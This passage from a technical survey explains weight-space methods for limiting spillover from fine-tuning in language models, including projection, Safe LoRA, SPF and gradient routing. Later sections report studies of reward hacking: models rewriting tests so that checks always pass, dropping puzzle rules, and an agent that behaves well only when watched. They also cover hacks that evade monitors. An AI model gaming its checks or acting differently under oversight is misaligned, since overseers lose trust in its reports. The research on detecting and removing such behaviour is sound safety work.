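P = I − UUᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and UUᵀg is the part of g that the projection removes.

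Suppose a model has two weights and the protected direction is (1, 0). Projection changes the gradient (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 0.6), reducing its squared length from 1 to 0.36. If the task needs the protected direction, the gradient might be (1, 0), and projection would remove all of it. A mask is a special case of projection in which each protected direction involves a single weight.

In a model with 8 billion weights, a single direction in weight space has 8 billion entries, so most methods handle one weight matrix at a time. If a layer computes y = Wx, the developer can apply P on either side of the update ΔW. Using PΔW leaves the layer's output along the protected directions unchanged for every input. With ΔWP, the part of the input along the protected directions doesn't affect the change in output, so any input that lies entirely within those directions gives the same output as before.

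### Where the protected directions come from

The oldest approach takes the protected directions from gradients on data where the developer wants to preserve the model's behavior. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) names two early methods of this kind, OGD and GPM, for networks that learn several tasks in turn. Removing an old example's gradient directions from each new step keeps the output on that example the same, to first order. The paper also argues that forgetting depends on the angle between the old and new tasks' gradients, and that LoRA rank matters only when those gradients are similar. The evidence is cleaner in synthetic tests, where forgetting varied by about 0.8% across ranks, than on real benchmarks, where it varied by 10–19%.

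O-LoRA (2023) takes its protected directions from earlier adapters. It trains a new adapter BA for each task and adds a penalty to the loss, ‖BᵢᵀB‖², for each earlier adapter i (*Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning*, 2025). The penalty is the sum of the squared dot products between the old and new columns of B. With an old column (1, 0) and a new one (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.64, and it falls to zero if the new column turns to (0, 1). Because this is a penalty and not an exact projection, training can leave some overlap if that improves the fit. O-LoRA also protects only what earlier adapters learned, so the first adapter trains without this penalty and the original model's behaviour is not protected. A newer version, *Latent-LoRA* (2026), freezes the large matrices and trains only an r × r matrix between them, so calculating the overlap between tasks takes little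 compute.

Null-space editing starts from inputs whose outputs must not change. In AlphaEdit (2025), a method for changing facts stored in a model, these inputs are the columns of a matrix K₀, and P satisfies PK₀ = 0. The edited layer therefore gives

(W + ΔWP)K₀ = WK₀

which is exactly the original output. Suppose the preserved input is (1, 0) and the edit would add (0.8, 0.6) to a row of W. Projection turns the addition into (0, 0.6), so the output for (1, 0) stays the same. For the slightly different input (1, 0.1), however, it changes by 0.06.

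*FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that a finite sample of inputs gives only an approximate null space, so some of each edit leaks into knowledge the developer wanted to preserve. A larger sample covers more inputs, but those inputs may together use every direction at least slightly. No exact null space then remains, and the developer has to treat weakly used directions as unused. *BetaEdit* (2026) studies how the leak builds up over a series of edits. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) recalculates the null space at every edit, whereas AlphaEdit keeps it fixed. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) applies null spaces to LoRA training, aiming to preserve a model's responses to harmful prompts.

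### Safe LoRA

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the part of an update that lies along the chosen directions, whereas the usual projection removes it. The method subtracts a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained chat version and treats the difference, V, as a guide to safe directions. After ordinary LoRA training, it projects the update onto V in the layers where projection changes the update's direction most.

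In one test, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 45.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. Projecting the updates in seven layers cut that to 8.8%, and the summary score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%.

It is less clear that V separates safe changes from unsafe ones. For speed, Hsu and colleagues replaced the exact projection with

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

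where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. A true projection keeps some directions whole and removes the others, but C multiplies each direction by a number that depends on the size of V. For a square matrix, the average multiplier equals the root-mean-square entry of V. If that entry is 0.01, C shrinks an average direction to 1% of its length.

Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by almost erasing the update in the chosen layers. When Hsu and colleagues trained the same model only on harmful examples and projected every layer, it scored 1.055 for harmfulness and 6.34 for conversation quality. The original model scored 1.058 and 6.31, so projection came close to undoing the training. Deleting the updates in the same seven layers would be a useful control for the summary experiment. *SafeMERGE* (2025) proposes something similar as a method, merging selected fine-tuned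 layers with those of the safety-trained model.

### Testing the supposed safety directions

Safe LoRA and methods that project updates away from safety directions both assume that those directions have a special connection to safety. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) tested this assumption on five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B.

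The researchers took candidate safety directions from two differences in weights. The first was the developer's aligned model minus its base model, as in Safe LoRA, and the second was a base model they had fine-tuned on safe answers minus the same model before fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, they used singular value decomposition (SVD) to rank directions by how much of the difference lay along them, then selected the top 1% to 99%.

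They then fine-tuned the safer models on 20,000 maths problems, on 4,000 harmful answers, or on a contaminated mixture with 20% harmful data. After training, they either kept only the part of the update inside the chosen subspace (parallel projection) or removed that part (orthogonal projection). As controls, they used directions picked at random from the full set that the SVD produced, and directions taken from a random matrix. They measured usefulness by accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini rate answers to AdvBench requests from 1 to 5.

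The table gives the corresponding results for Llama 2 7B. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 20% on maths and 1.74 for harmfulness. Without projection, maths training raised accuracy to 30%, and harmful training raised harmfulness to 3.41. "Random" is the control that draws from the SVD's own directions.

| Directions kept | Maths, top directions | Maths, random | Harmfulness, top directions | Harmfulness, random |
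|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 20% | 1.81 | 1.74 |
| 25% | 24% | 23% | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| 50% | 26% | 25% | 2.61 | 2.09 |
| 75% | 28% | 28% | 2.90 | 2.63 |
| 99% | 29% | 29% | 3.15 | 3.13 |

Keeping a harmful update within the top alignment directions left it more harmful than keeping it within random ones, the opposite of what should happen if the top directions were safe. With half the directions kept, the top ones preserved about 52% of the rise in harmfulness and the random ones about 21%. The top directions also preserved slightly more of the maths gain. Every kind of subspace held a share of the update's squared length roughly in proportion to its number of directions, so the top directions did not preserve more of these effects by containing more of the update. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in the top directions has a large effect on behaviour, good or bad.

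The orthogonal test used the contaminated data, where a developer would want to remove the harm and keep the maths. Removing the top directions lowered harmfulness and usefulness together. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did when Ponkshe and colleagues removed random directions, but maths accuracy fell faster, so targeting the supposed safety directions was worse than choosing at random. (They describe this result in the text and plots. The accompanying tables carry the caption of the parallel test, and their scores rise with the number of directions instead of falling.)

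Several checks support the result. MMLU accuracy stayed stable in the two models checked, so projection was removing newly learned maths rather than damaging the model in general. Those models also refused few harmless requests. Projecting one layer at a time did not separate safety from maths in any of the ten layers tested. The main findings also held for a model trained for safety with a different method, direct preference optimisation.

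Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates. Their overlap measure is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 for identical ones; for the single directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) it is 0.64. The harmful update overlapped most with the maths update. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful and alignment updates should have overlapped most, because both change safety, though in opposite ways. With the safety-tuned models, the maths and safety updates overlapped most.

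This comparison is weaker evidence than the projections. The maths and harmful updates came from the same starting model and similar training runs, whereas the alignment update came from the developer's much longer process, so some of the overlap could reflect how the models were trained rather than what they learned. The safety-tuned models were also not very safe. Llama 2 7B still scored 3.54 for harmfulness after safety tuning, compared with 1.74 for the developer's aligned version, so the update from safety tuning may contain little that is specific to safety.

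In a further test, harmful prompts and maths prompts produced activations in overlapping subspaces, and the activations from two sets of harmful prompts were not always more similar to each other than to those from the maths prompts. Null-space methods that protect the input directions used by harmful prompts may therefore also restrict what the model can learn about maths.

### Projecting during training

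Defenders of projection can reply that the study tested linear subspaces taken from whole-model differences, and that directions computed for particular inputs or tasks may behave differently. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that activation steering can find directions with a strong effect on refusal in a given model, but they dispute that such directions form a stable subspace specific to safety.

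The result also depends on whether the projection is applied during training or afterwards. In the earlier example with two weights, training had to raise the output on (1, 1) by 1, and the ordinary update was (0.5, 0.5). Removing the first weight's change after training leaves (0, 0.5), which raises the output by only 0.5. Projecting at every training step gives (0, 1), which raises it by the full 1, because the second weight can make up for the first. The loss of maths in the orthogonal test therefore doesn't show how much a model could have learned with the restriction in place from the start.

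Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, combined both ideas in a method called SPF. At each step, it computes one gradient from a batch of task examples and another from a single refusal, the answer "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." to a question about bypassing safety checks. If the dot product of the two gradients is zero or positive, the task step goes ahead unchanged. If it is negative, the step would make the refusal less likely. SPF then finds the top k output directions of the safety gradient in each weight matrix and removes them from the task gradient G:

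G ← G − UUᵀG

Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples raised its compliance with harmful instructions from 1.5% to 95.5%. Training on the same examples with SPF resulted in 1.9% compliance. In the closest match to the contaminated experiment, the model was trained on maths problems mixed with those 100 examples. Ordinary training gave 97.4% compliance and 84.9% maths accuracy, while SPF gave 0% and 84.7%. The results are not directly comparable with those of Ponkshe and colleagues, because harmful examples made up only about 1% of this mixture and 20% of theirs. Still, SPF prevented harmful compliance with almost no loss of maths accuracy, a separation not seen in the orthogonal test.

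SPF worked best when it protected 10 to 20 directions per matrix. With 100 or 1,000, maths accuracy fell noticeably. The theory predicts this drop when the protected directions include some that the task needs. Ponkshe and colleagues' smallest subspace had about 40 directions in a matrix with 4,096 rows, and most of their subspaces had over 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues argue that so few directions are enough because safety gradients are simple. In Llama, the top 10 directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's squared size, compared with 45% for maths and 35% for code. But a weight matrix's gradient on one example is a sum of one rank-1 term per token, so short, similar refusals may produce only a few strong directions even if safe behaviour as a whole depends on many more.

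SPF recalculates the directions at every step, so it avoids the objection from Springer and colleagues that fixed directions go out of date. But its guarantee has gaps. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, whose rescaling can partly undo the projection. In the first toy model, projecting away from (1, 1) left (−0.5, 0.5). If AdamW halves the first entry, the step becomes (−0.25, 0.5), which again moves partly along (1, 1). The proof also treats the projected step as being at right angles to the whole safety gradient, but SPF removes only the gradient's top k directions.

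SPF's rule for when to project is also one-sided: it blocks steps that weaken refusal but allows steps that strengthen it. Mistral-7B complied with 23.6% of harmful instructions before fine-tuning and 1.8% after maths training with SPF. Most developers would welcome this drop, but it is a large change in off-target behaviour, and a test on harmless requests would show whether the model had become too ready to refuse.

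### Other evidence for and against separate safety directions

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, also took directions from particular inputs. They collected the activations that enter each layer on harmful prompts paired with refusals, found the main directions U of those activations, and rewrote the weights W as WU. Each entry of WU is part of the layer's response to one of these directions. They scored the entries by their gradients on the safety data and froze the top 10%.

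On a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average score of 53.84 across four kinds of attack, where lower is safer. Freezing 10% of the ordinary weights reduced the score to 33.95, and freezing 50% reduced it to 18.43. Freezing 10% in the new coordinates reduced it to 14.67, which supports the view that safety is easier to isolate in combinations of weights than in single weights. The comparison doesn't include task scores, so it can't show whether the versions learned equally well.

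The method of safety training may also matter. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that safety training with LoRA changed the weights in directions nearly at right angles to the model's main ones, with a similarity typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues used full fine-tuning for their safety-tuned models, so LoRA might have produced more distinct safety directions. But directions that are distinct from the original weights may still overlap with the update for a later task.

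By contrast, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that current methods for locating safety-related weights don't find a stable region. They applied published methods to ten datasets and measured how much the ten resulting regions overlapped. For a method that selects neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the overlap was 0.62, but it fell to 0.16 once they excluded neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests.

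Their overlap measure is stricter than it looks, because it counts only what all ten regions share. If each dataset recovered a random 83% of one true region and nothing else, the ten-way overlap would be only about 0.16. The large drop after excluding ordinary neurons is stronger evidence than the overlap, and it is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' view that safety and usefulness rely on many of the same mechanisms.

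Most of these experiments measure refusals, which are a poor guide to emergent misalignment. The insecure-code models that Betley and colleagues trained mostly still refused harmful requests, so a projection could preserve refusals and still let emergent misalignment develop. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety constraints designed for LoRA reduce emergent misalignment but do not remove it.

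## Sending different training data to different weights

A projection or a fixed mask applies the same restriction to every training example. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that gives each kind of example its own mask. The developer chooses before training which weights will learn an unwanted behaviour, so no one has to find them afterwards through circuit discovery.

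### The backward-pass rule

A training step has a forward pass, in which the network computes its output, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to find each gradient. If a value v inside the network feeds into later values u, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂v = Σ (∂L/∂u) · (∂u/∂v)

with one term for each u. Gradient routing multiplies every term by a number α, which the developer sets for that connection and that training example:

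routed gradient at v = Σ α · (routed gradient at u) · (∂u/∂v)

If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 stops the example from training anything through that connection, and a negative α pushes the weights the opposite way. The forward pass is unchanged, so the masks affect which weights an example updates but not the model's current output on it.

In practice, Cloud and colleagues mask the outputs of a few layers. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, this takes two lines per layer:

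```
act = layer(x)
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

The `detach()` function returns the same numbers, but the backward pass treats them as constants. The gradient flows back through the layer's output as usual where the mask is 1 and stops where it is 0. The next layer receives the same numbers either way.

One experiment routed a single token, "California", to one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 of a model with 303 million weights. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though only "California" had been routed there.

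### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues use three steps to remove a capability from a language model. First, they add neurons to some layers (expand). Then they train the network, but on selected words in the unwanted text they lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the added neurons do most of the learning (route). Finally, they delete the added neurons (ablate) and fine-tune briefly on the wanted text to repair the damage.

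One test of this approach used simple children's stories and a model with 28 million weights. Stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland made up 20% of the data, and the aim was a model that predicted those stories badly and all others well. When every forest story was labelled, data filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of training, produced the removal that best survived retraining. When only some were labelled, Expand-Route-Ablate raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, and kept this advantage after retraining on 64 forest stories. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

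A test on a model with 700 million weights is harder to interpret. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and by 1.94 on general web text, so the immediate damage was not selective. After a short repair on general text and retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology text but only 0.03 above it on general text. The repair used far more varied data than the biology retraining, which made this gap more likely. When the researchers instead retrained on the ordinary training mixture, the loss on general text almost returned to its original value while the loss on biology text stayed about 0.1 above it, so some selective removal remained.

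### How absorption makes up for missing labels

Routing is useful when a developer can label only some of the unwanted data, since filtering seems simpler when all of it can be labelled. Training on an unlabelled forest story updates the whole network, including the removable neurons, and Cloud and colleagues suggest that those neurons absorb much of what the network learns from it. The removable neurons have already learned features from the labelled stories that help to predict forest stories, so the prediction error on an unlabelled one is smaller and the other weights have less to learn.

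In a toy model of this effect, the output on forest stories is r + f, where r is a weight that stays and f is a removable one. Both start at 0, and the training target is 1. Labelled stories change only f, raising it to, say, 0.8. On unlabelled stories, gradient descent splits the remaining error of 0.2 equally between the two weights, so r ends at 0.1 and f at 0.9. Deleting f leaves an output of 0.1. If the developer had instead filtered out the labelled stories and trained normally on the unlabelled ones, the output would have reached 1, with no removable weight to delete.

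The removable weights can also account for more than an equal share of the correction. A weight's gradient is proportional to the signal that the weight multiplies. If forest stories produce a signal of 3 at the removable weight and 1 at the other, one training step changes the removable weight three times as much. That change also multiplies a signal three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the change in output, or nine-tenths of the total.

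Both effects require the removable neurons to be active on unlabelled data. In an older design called DEMix, each story runs through only one of two modules, one for forest stories and one for everything else. An unlabelled forest story goes to the general module, so the removable forest module can't learn from it. When Cloud and colleagues deleted the forest module from a DEMix model, the loss on forest stories rose only if every forest story had been labelled.

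### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changed how the masks work. Its method, selective gradient masking, splits the attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer into a small "forget" part, which the developer will delete, and a large "retain" part. The method treats three kinds of training data differently.

| Training data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that learn |
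|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Normal | Retain gradients set to zero | Forget only |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | Both |
| Labelled as wanted | Forget weights set to zero | Normal | Retain only |

The last row trains the model to work without the forget weights, so deleting them later does less damage.

This method sets the gradients of weights to zero, whereas Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at activations. A small example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a layer computes h = ax and the network outputs y = bh + x, where a and b are retain weights and x equals an earlier forget weight, c. All three weights are 1, and the derivative of the loss with respect to y is also 1. The table gives the gradients of a, b and c on an unwanted example.

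| Weight | Ordinary training | Gradient blocked at h | Gradients of a and b set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (retain) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b (retain) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c (forget) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Blocking the gradient at h protects a, but b comes after h, so it still learns from the unwanted example. The block also halves the gradient that reaches c, the forget weight. Setting the gradients of a and b to zero protects both and leaves c's gradient unchanged.

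The earlier method also left most layers unmasked, which gave unwanted data other ways to affect the retain weights. To check the role of weights like b, Shilov and colleagues tested a version of their own method that left each block's output weights unmasked. This version separated wanted from unwanted knowledge less well than either the full method or filtering.

### Measuring leakage

Shilov and colleagues used children's stories in English and Spanish to measure how much the retain weights learned from unlabelled examples. The model had 64 million weights, and Spanish was the language to remove. The forget weights were those of one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons.

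In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, which came to 144 million tokens. After training they deleted the forget weights and measured the loss on Spanish. They also trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, to find out how much Spanish would produce the same loss. The answer was 965,000 tokens, so

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

By this measure, the remaining weights learned as much from the unlabelled Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 0.7% of that text. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In the 64-million-weight model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million weights.

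The leakage ratio may be too low, because deleting weights can make a model assign extremely small probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model retains some knowledge of Spanish. In most of their experiments, the researchers corrected for this by retraining a single adjustment for each vocabulary token, but they didn't do so when measuring leakage. An ordinary model trained on fewer Spanish tokens has a higher loss on Spanish, so omitting the correction would make leakage look smaller.

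They also looked for absorption directly by measuring gradients relative to the size of the weights. Unmasked Spanish examples produced larger relative gradients in the forget weights than in the retain weights, as expected if absorption occurs. But the retain weights received gradients of similar size from Spanish and English. The researchers suggest that the direction of these gradients may matter more than their size.

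### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

In the Wikipedia experiment, a real classifier labeled each article with one main topic. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter dropped only the biology articles. A strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science, where more biology was likely to appear.

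At any given loss on general topics, selective gradient masking produced a higher biology loss than either filter. To measure the harm to other knowledge, the researchers estimated how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
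| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

On general topics, the routed model did as well as an ordinary one trained with 5% less computation (the main text gives 6%). The filtered models did better than an ordinary one on these topics because they spent the same computation on more general text. The masked model kept more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the strictly filtered model, but much less than the weakly filtered one.

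Before deletion, the model should in principle give trusted users its full abilities. In this experiment it was already poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%, because so few weights could learn from biology articles. A looser mask reduced the biology penalty before deletion to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was still 88%.

The researchers then tried to restore the models' knowledge of biology by fine-tuning on an equal mix of biology and other articles, until each model's loss matched that of a model trained on everything. RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal signals on unwanted text, lost its effect after 50 steps. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and both the strictly filtered and the masked models took 350.

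Some of the masked model's resistance to relearning biology could come from being a slightly worse model overall. When the researchers compared it with filtered models stopped early, at about the same general loss, it needed roughly as many fine-tuning steps to recover the biology as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, so deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. Recovering the biology still took about seven times as much fine-tuning as after RMU.

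### From new models to existing ones

In all these experiments, the researchers trained the models from scratch. In the largest, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave models a shared core and a small removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When all the data was labelled, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Training LoRA adapters on top of a filtered model, a simpler way to keep a subject in removable weights, also came close to filtering.

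The methods' results diverged when Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data in an experiment with 800 million weights. After deletion, the routed model's loss on the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both filtering and LoRA. The researchers attribute the difference to absorption but have not tested this directly. They also don't know whether the separation would survive later fine-tuning.

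Gradient routing has proved difficult to apply to a model that is already trained. Its developers tried several ways to use Expand-Route-Ablate as a fine-tuning method for unlearning, and none worked. One of them suspected that it is too late once a model has settled on particular ways of representing concepts. Routing controls where new learning goes, so by itself it doesn't move knowledge already spread across the network. This is less of a problem for someone who wants to contain what fine-tuning adds.

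### Moving existing knowledge into removable experts

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to move some existing knowledge in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts per layer, of which the router picks eight.

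The researchers added eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts that hazardous text activated more than general text did, and weakened the originals. They then continued training, updating only the new experts on hazardous text. On general text, they switched off the new experts and updated only the old ones. They used additional losses to train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them. Finally, they deleted the new experts and used RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remained.

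The table shows results for biology on Qwen3.5. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing gives 25%.

| Version | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU alone, on the original model | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same, with the new experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |

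Deleting the experts removed only part of the knowledge, and RMU alone lowered the WMDP score more than deletion did. But the new experts did hold a great deal of hazardous knowledge, because putting them back raised the score by 48 points (last row). On another model, Intern-S2, deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts hardly changed the score. Jin and colleagues report that deletion lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score by less than 3 points, which is the gap between the last two rows. The drop from the original model is 5.2 points. Across the three models they tested, more than half of the MMLU loss in the biology experiments came from biology and health questions.

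They then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, putting the new experts back into their own model beforehand and deleting them again afterwards. Their model's WMDP-Bio score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, while that of a separately tuned RMU model rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. When they fine-tuned their model without the new experts, its score rose to 63.0%. Anyone who downloaded the public version wouldn't have those experts either, so the 42.8% applies to a developer's own fine-tuning before release and doesn't measure the model's resistance to later changes by users.

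The difference between 42.8% and 63.0% is also some of the best evidence that separation can contain spillover from fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used no masks or labels, and its data left out life-science subjects, yet it revived knowledge of hazardous biology. When the new experts were in place during fine-tuning, deleting them afterward removed much of the revived knowledge. The researchers think this happened because the router kept sending related text to the new experts.

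### Routing reward hacking into an adapter

Reward hacking means earning a high training score in a way the developer did not intend, for example by altering a program's tests instead of solving the problem. A developer can penalise the hacks that a monitor flags, but the hacks it misses then become the best way to score. In a small grid world, Cloud and colleagues found that an agent trained this way avoided the wrong target when the supervisor could see and went to it otherwise. Routing the two behaviours to separate modules worked better when there were few labels, because the developer could switch off the module for the unwanted behaviour.

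In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models. They froze an existing model and added two adapters, one to keep and one to delete. Attempts that a monitor flagged as hacks trained only the removable adapter, at double strength, while unflagged attempts trained both. The adapter to keep also trained alone on a similar task with no opportunity to hack. The monitor never changed the reward for an attempt, so training did not favour hacks that the monitor missed.

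The optimiser, Adam, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. If routing doubled every gradient in the removable adapter, the estimate would also double and the step would stay the same. Ward and colleagues therefore calculated the estimate from the gradients as they were before routing.

They tested the method on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return both a solution and the function that checks it, so it could cheat by writing a check that always passed, dropping the rule that each number may appear only once, or solving an easier puzzle. The monitor caught only the checks that always passed.

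With a penalty for flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing the check but dropped the rule on about 26% of attempts. With routing, it replaced the check on up to 38% of attempts during training, but deleting the adapter afterward brought all forms of hacking close to zero. After the deletion, the model's solve rate on a version of the puzzles with no way to cheat was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Without routing, when both adapters trained on every attempt, deleting one left a hacking rate of about 22%.

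This experiment is weak evidence for absorption, because the hacks the monitor could not detect never became common. The model was already earning full reward by replacing the check, so it had little to gain from other hacks. In some smaller test environments, undetectable hacks appeared throughout training, and deleting the removable adapter still reduced them. However, the gradients there did not show the clear division between the two adapters that Shilov and colleagues had found. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the removable adapter makes hacks more likely in training, which leaves less for the other adapter to learn from them. This explanation corresponds to the shrinking error in the toy model rather than to an unequal split of each update.

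Fine-tuning on fixed examples rules out the explanation based on exploration, because the model doesn't choose what it trains on. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks, and labelled only a fifth of the hacks. They then tested each version of the model on 99 new tasks with an instruction to cheat. The routed model never cheated, while the original model and one trained only on honest sessions each cheated on about 30% of the tasks. The model trained without routing cheated on about 80%.

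A rate of zero is lower than the original model's, so besides preventing a new habit, this training stopped the model from following the instruction to cheat, which it had sometimes followed before. A developer who uses models to test security might not want that. Without the instruction, most methods had low hacking rates and the advantage of routing was less clear. The researchers ran each method only once.

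Routing can also remove too much. Unflagged honest attempts train both adapters, so deleting one may remove some of the skill the developer wants. In the smaller environments, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of six cases when training left out the additional runs for the adapter that is kept. If the model finds only hacks during training, it has no honest attempts to learn from.

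A related proposal uses one set of weights to generate a model's reasoning and another to generate its final answer. This only partly reduces spillover between them, because the text generated by one set still influences what the other generates.

### Adapters without labels

A blog post that Ward and colleagues cite describes an attempt to route reward hacking without labelling any of the model's own attempts. Its author gave Qwen3-4B programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the function grading its code. The author calculated the average difference in activations between cheating and honest solutions from about 20 pairs, as in activation steering, and used this direction to decide which attempts should train the removable adapter.

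With this method, the deployed model never hacked with the removable adapter switched off, compared with a hacking rate of 0.323 after ordinary training. But a placebo direction, calculated from text about vampires and werewolves, also reduced the rate to zero, and a random direction reduced it to 0.094.

The placebo exposed a flaw in the test. To speed up training, the author had added ready-made hacks from another source to each batch, while the model wrote the honest solutions itself. A direction could therefore separate the two groups by source without detecting cheating. When the model wrote every attempt, none of the directions reliably separated hacks from honest solutions. Even a direction fitted to the true labels scored only 0.69 out of 1 on a measure that rewards avoiding false alarms.

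The author then dropped the routing rule and used the direction only to set the adapters' starting weights. One adapter started with the direction's positive sign and the other with its negative sign, in the hope that hacking would be concentrated in the first. With both adapters active, the trained model hacked at a rate of 0.529. Resetting the first adapter to its starting weights cut this by about 63%, to 0.195.

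The starting direction may not explain much of that fall. When the author swapped the signs, which should have put the hacking in the adapter that stayed, the deployed model hacked at a rate of only 0.22. Its success rate on the problems was also similar, at 0.15 compared with 0.172. Much of the reduction could therefore come from undoing half of the training, regardless of which half.

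## Comparison with penalties on outputs and internal signals

Masks, projections and routing protect behaviour indirectly, by limiting how training can change the weights. The KL penalty instead adds any drift in the model's outputs to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · D(θ₀, θ)

L_task is the ordinary loss on the fine-tuning examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the average KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the current model's. Suppose the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the fine-tuned model gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

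The developer needs the original model and some text on which to compare it with the fine-tuned model, but doesn't have to find a circuit or a direction. With LoRA, switching off the adapter gives the original model's probabilities, so the developer doesn't need a second copy of the model in memory.

In the earlier two-weight example, the ordinary update is (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the developer protects the input (1, 0) by penalising the squared change in its output. Training then settles on (0, 1), the same update as with the first weight frozen, but the developer doesn't need to know which weight to freeze. If the developer also protects (0, 1), the penalty becomes equivalent to the earlier one on the size of the update, and it also weakens the intended change.

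The choice of text matters because the loss of safety depends on divergence on safety-related inputs, which may look nothing like the fine-tuning data, as Springer and colleagues point out.

### A benchmark of seven methods

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) compared seven ways of using a set of examples of good behaviour to limit spillover. The set was less than a quarter the size of the training data and deliberately left out many of the situations where the unwanted behaviour appears.

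Four of the methods work through outputs, activations or the training mix. The simplest adds the good examples to the training data, sometimes with extra weight. Another applies a KL penalty on the good examples, and a third penalises changes in the activations those examples produce at every layer. The fourth, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to prefer a good answer to a bad one. The other three methods, gradient projection, Safe LoRA and O-LoRA, are weight-space methods described earlier. The benchmark did not include masks or gradient routing.

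In the first task, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and wanted it to misbehave only on medical questions. This stands in for behaviour that is useful in one setting and harmful elsewhere. They had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. A language model scored the model's answers from 0 to 100, and answers below 80 counted as misaligned because the original model never scored lower than that.

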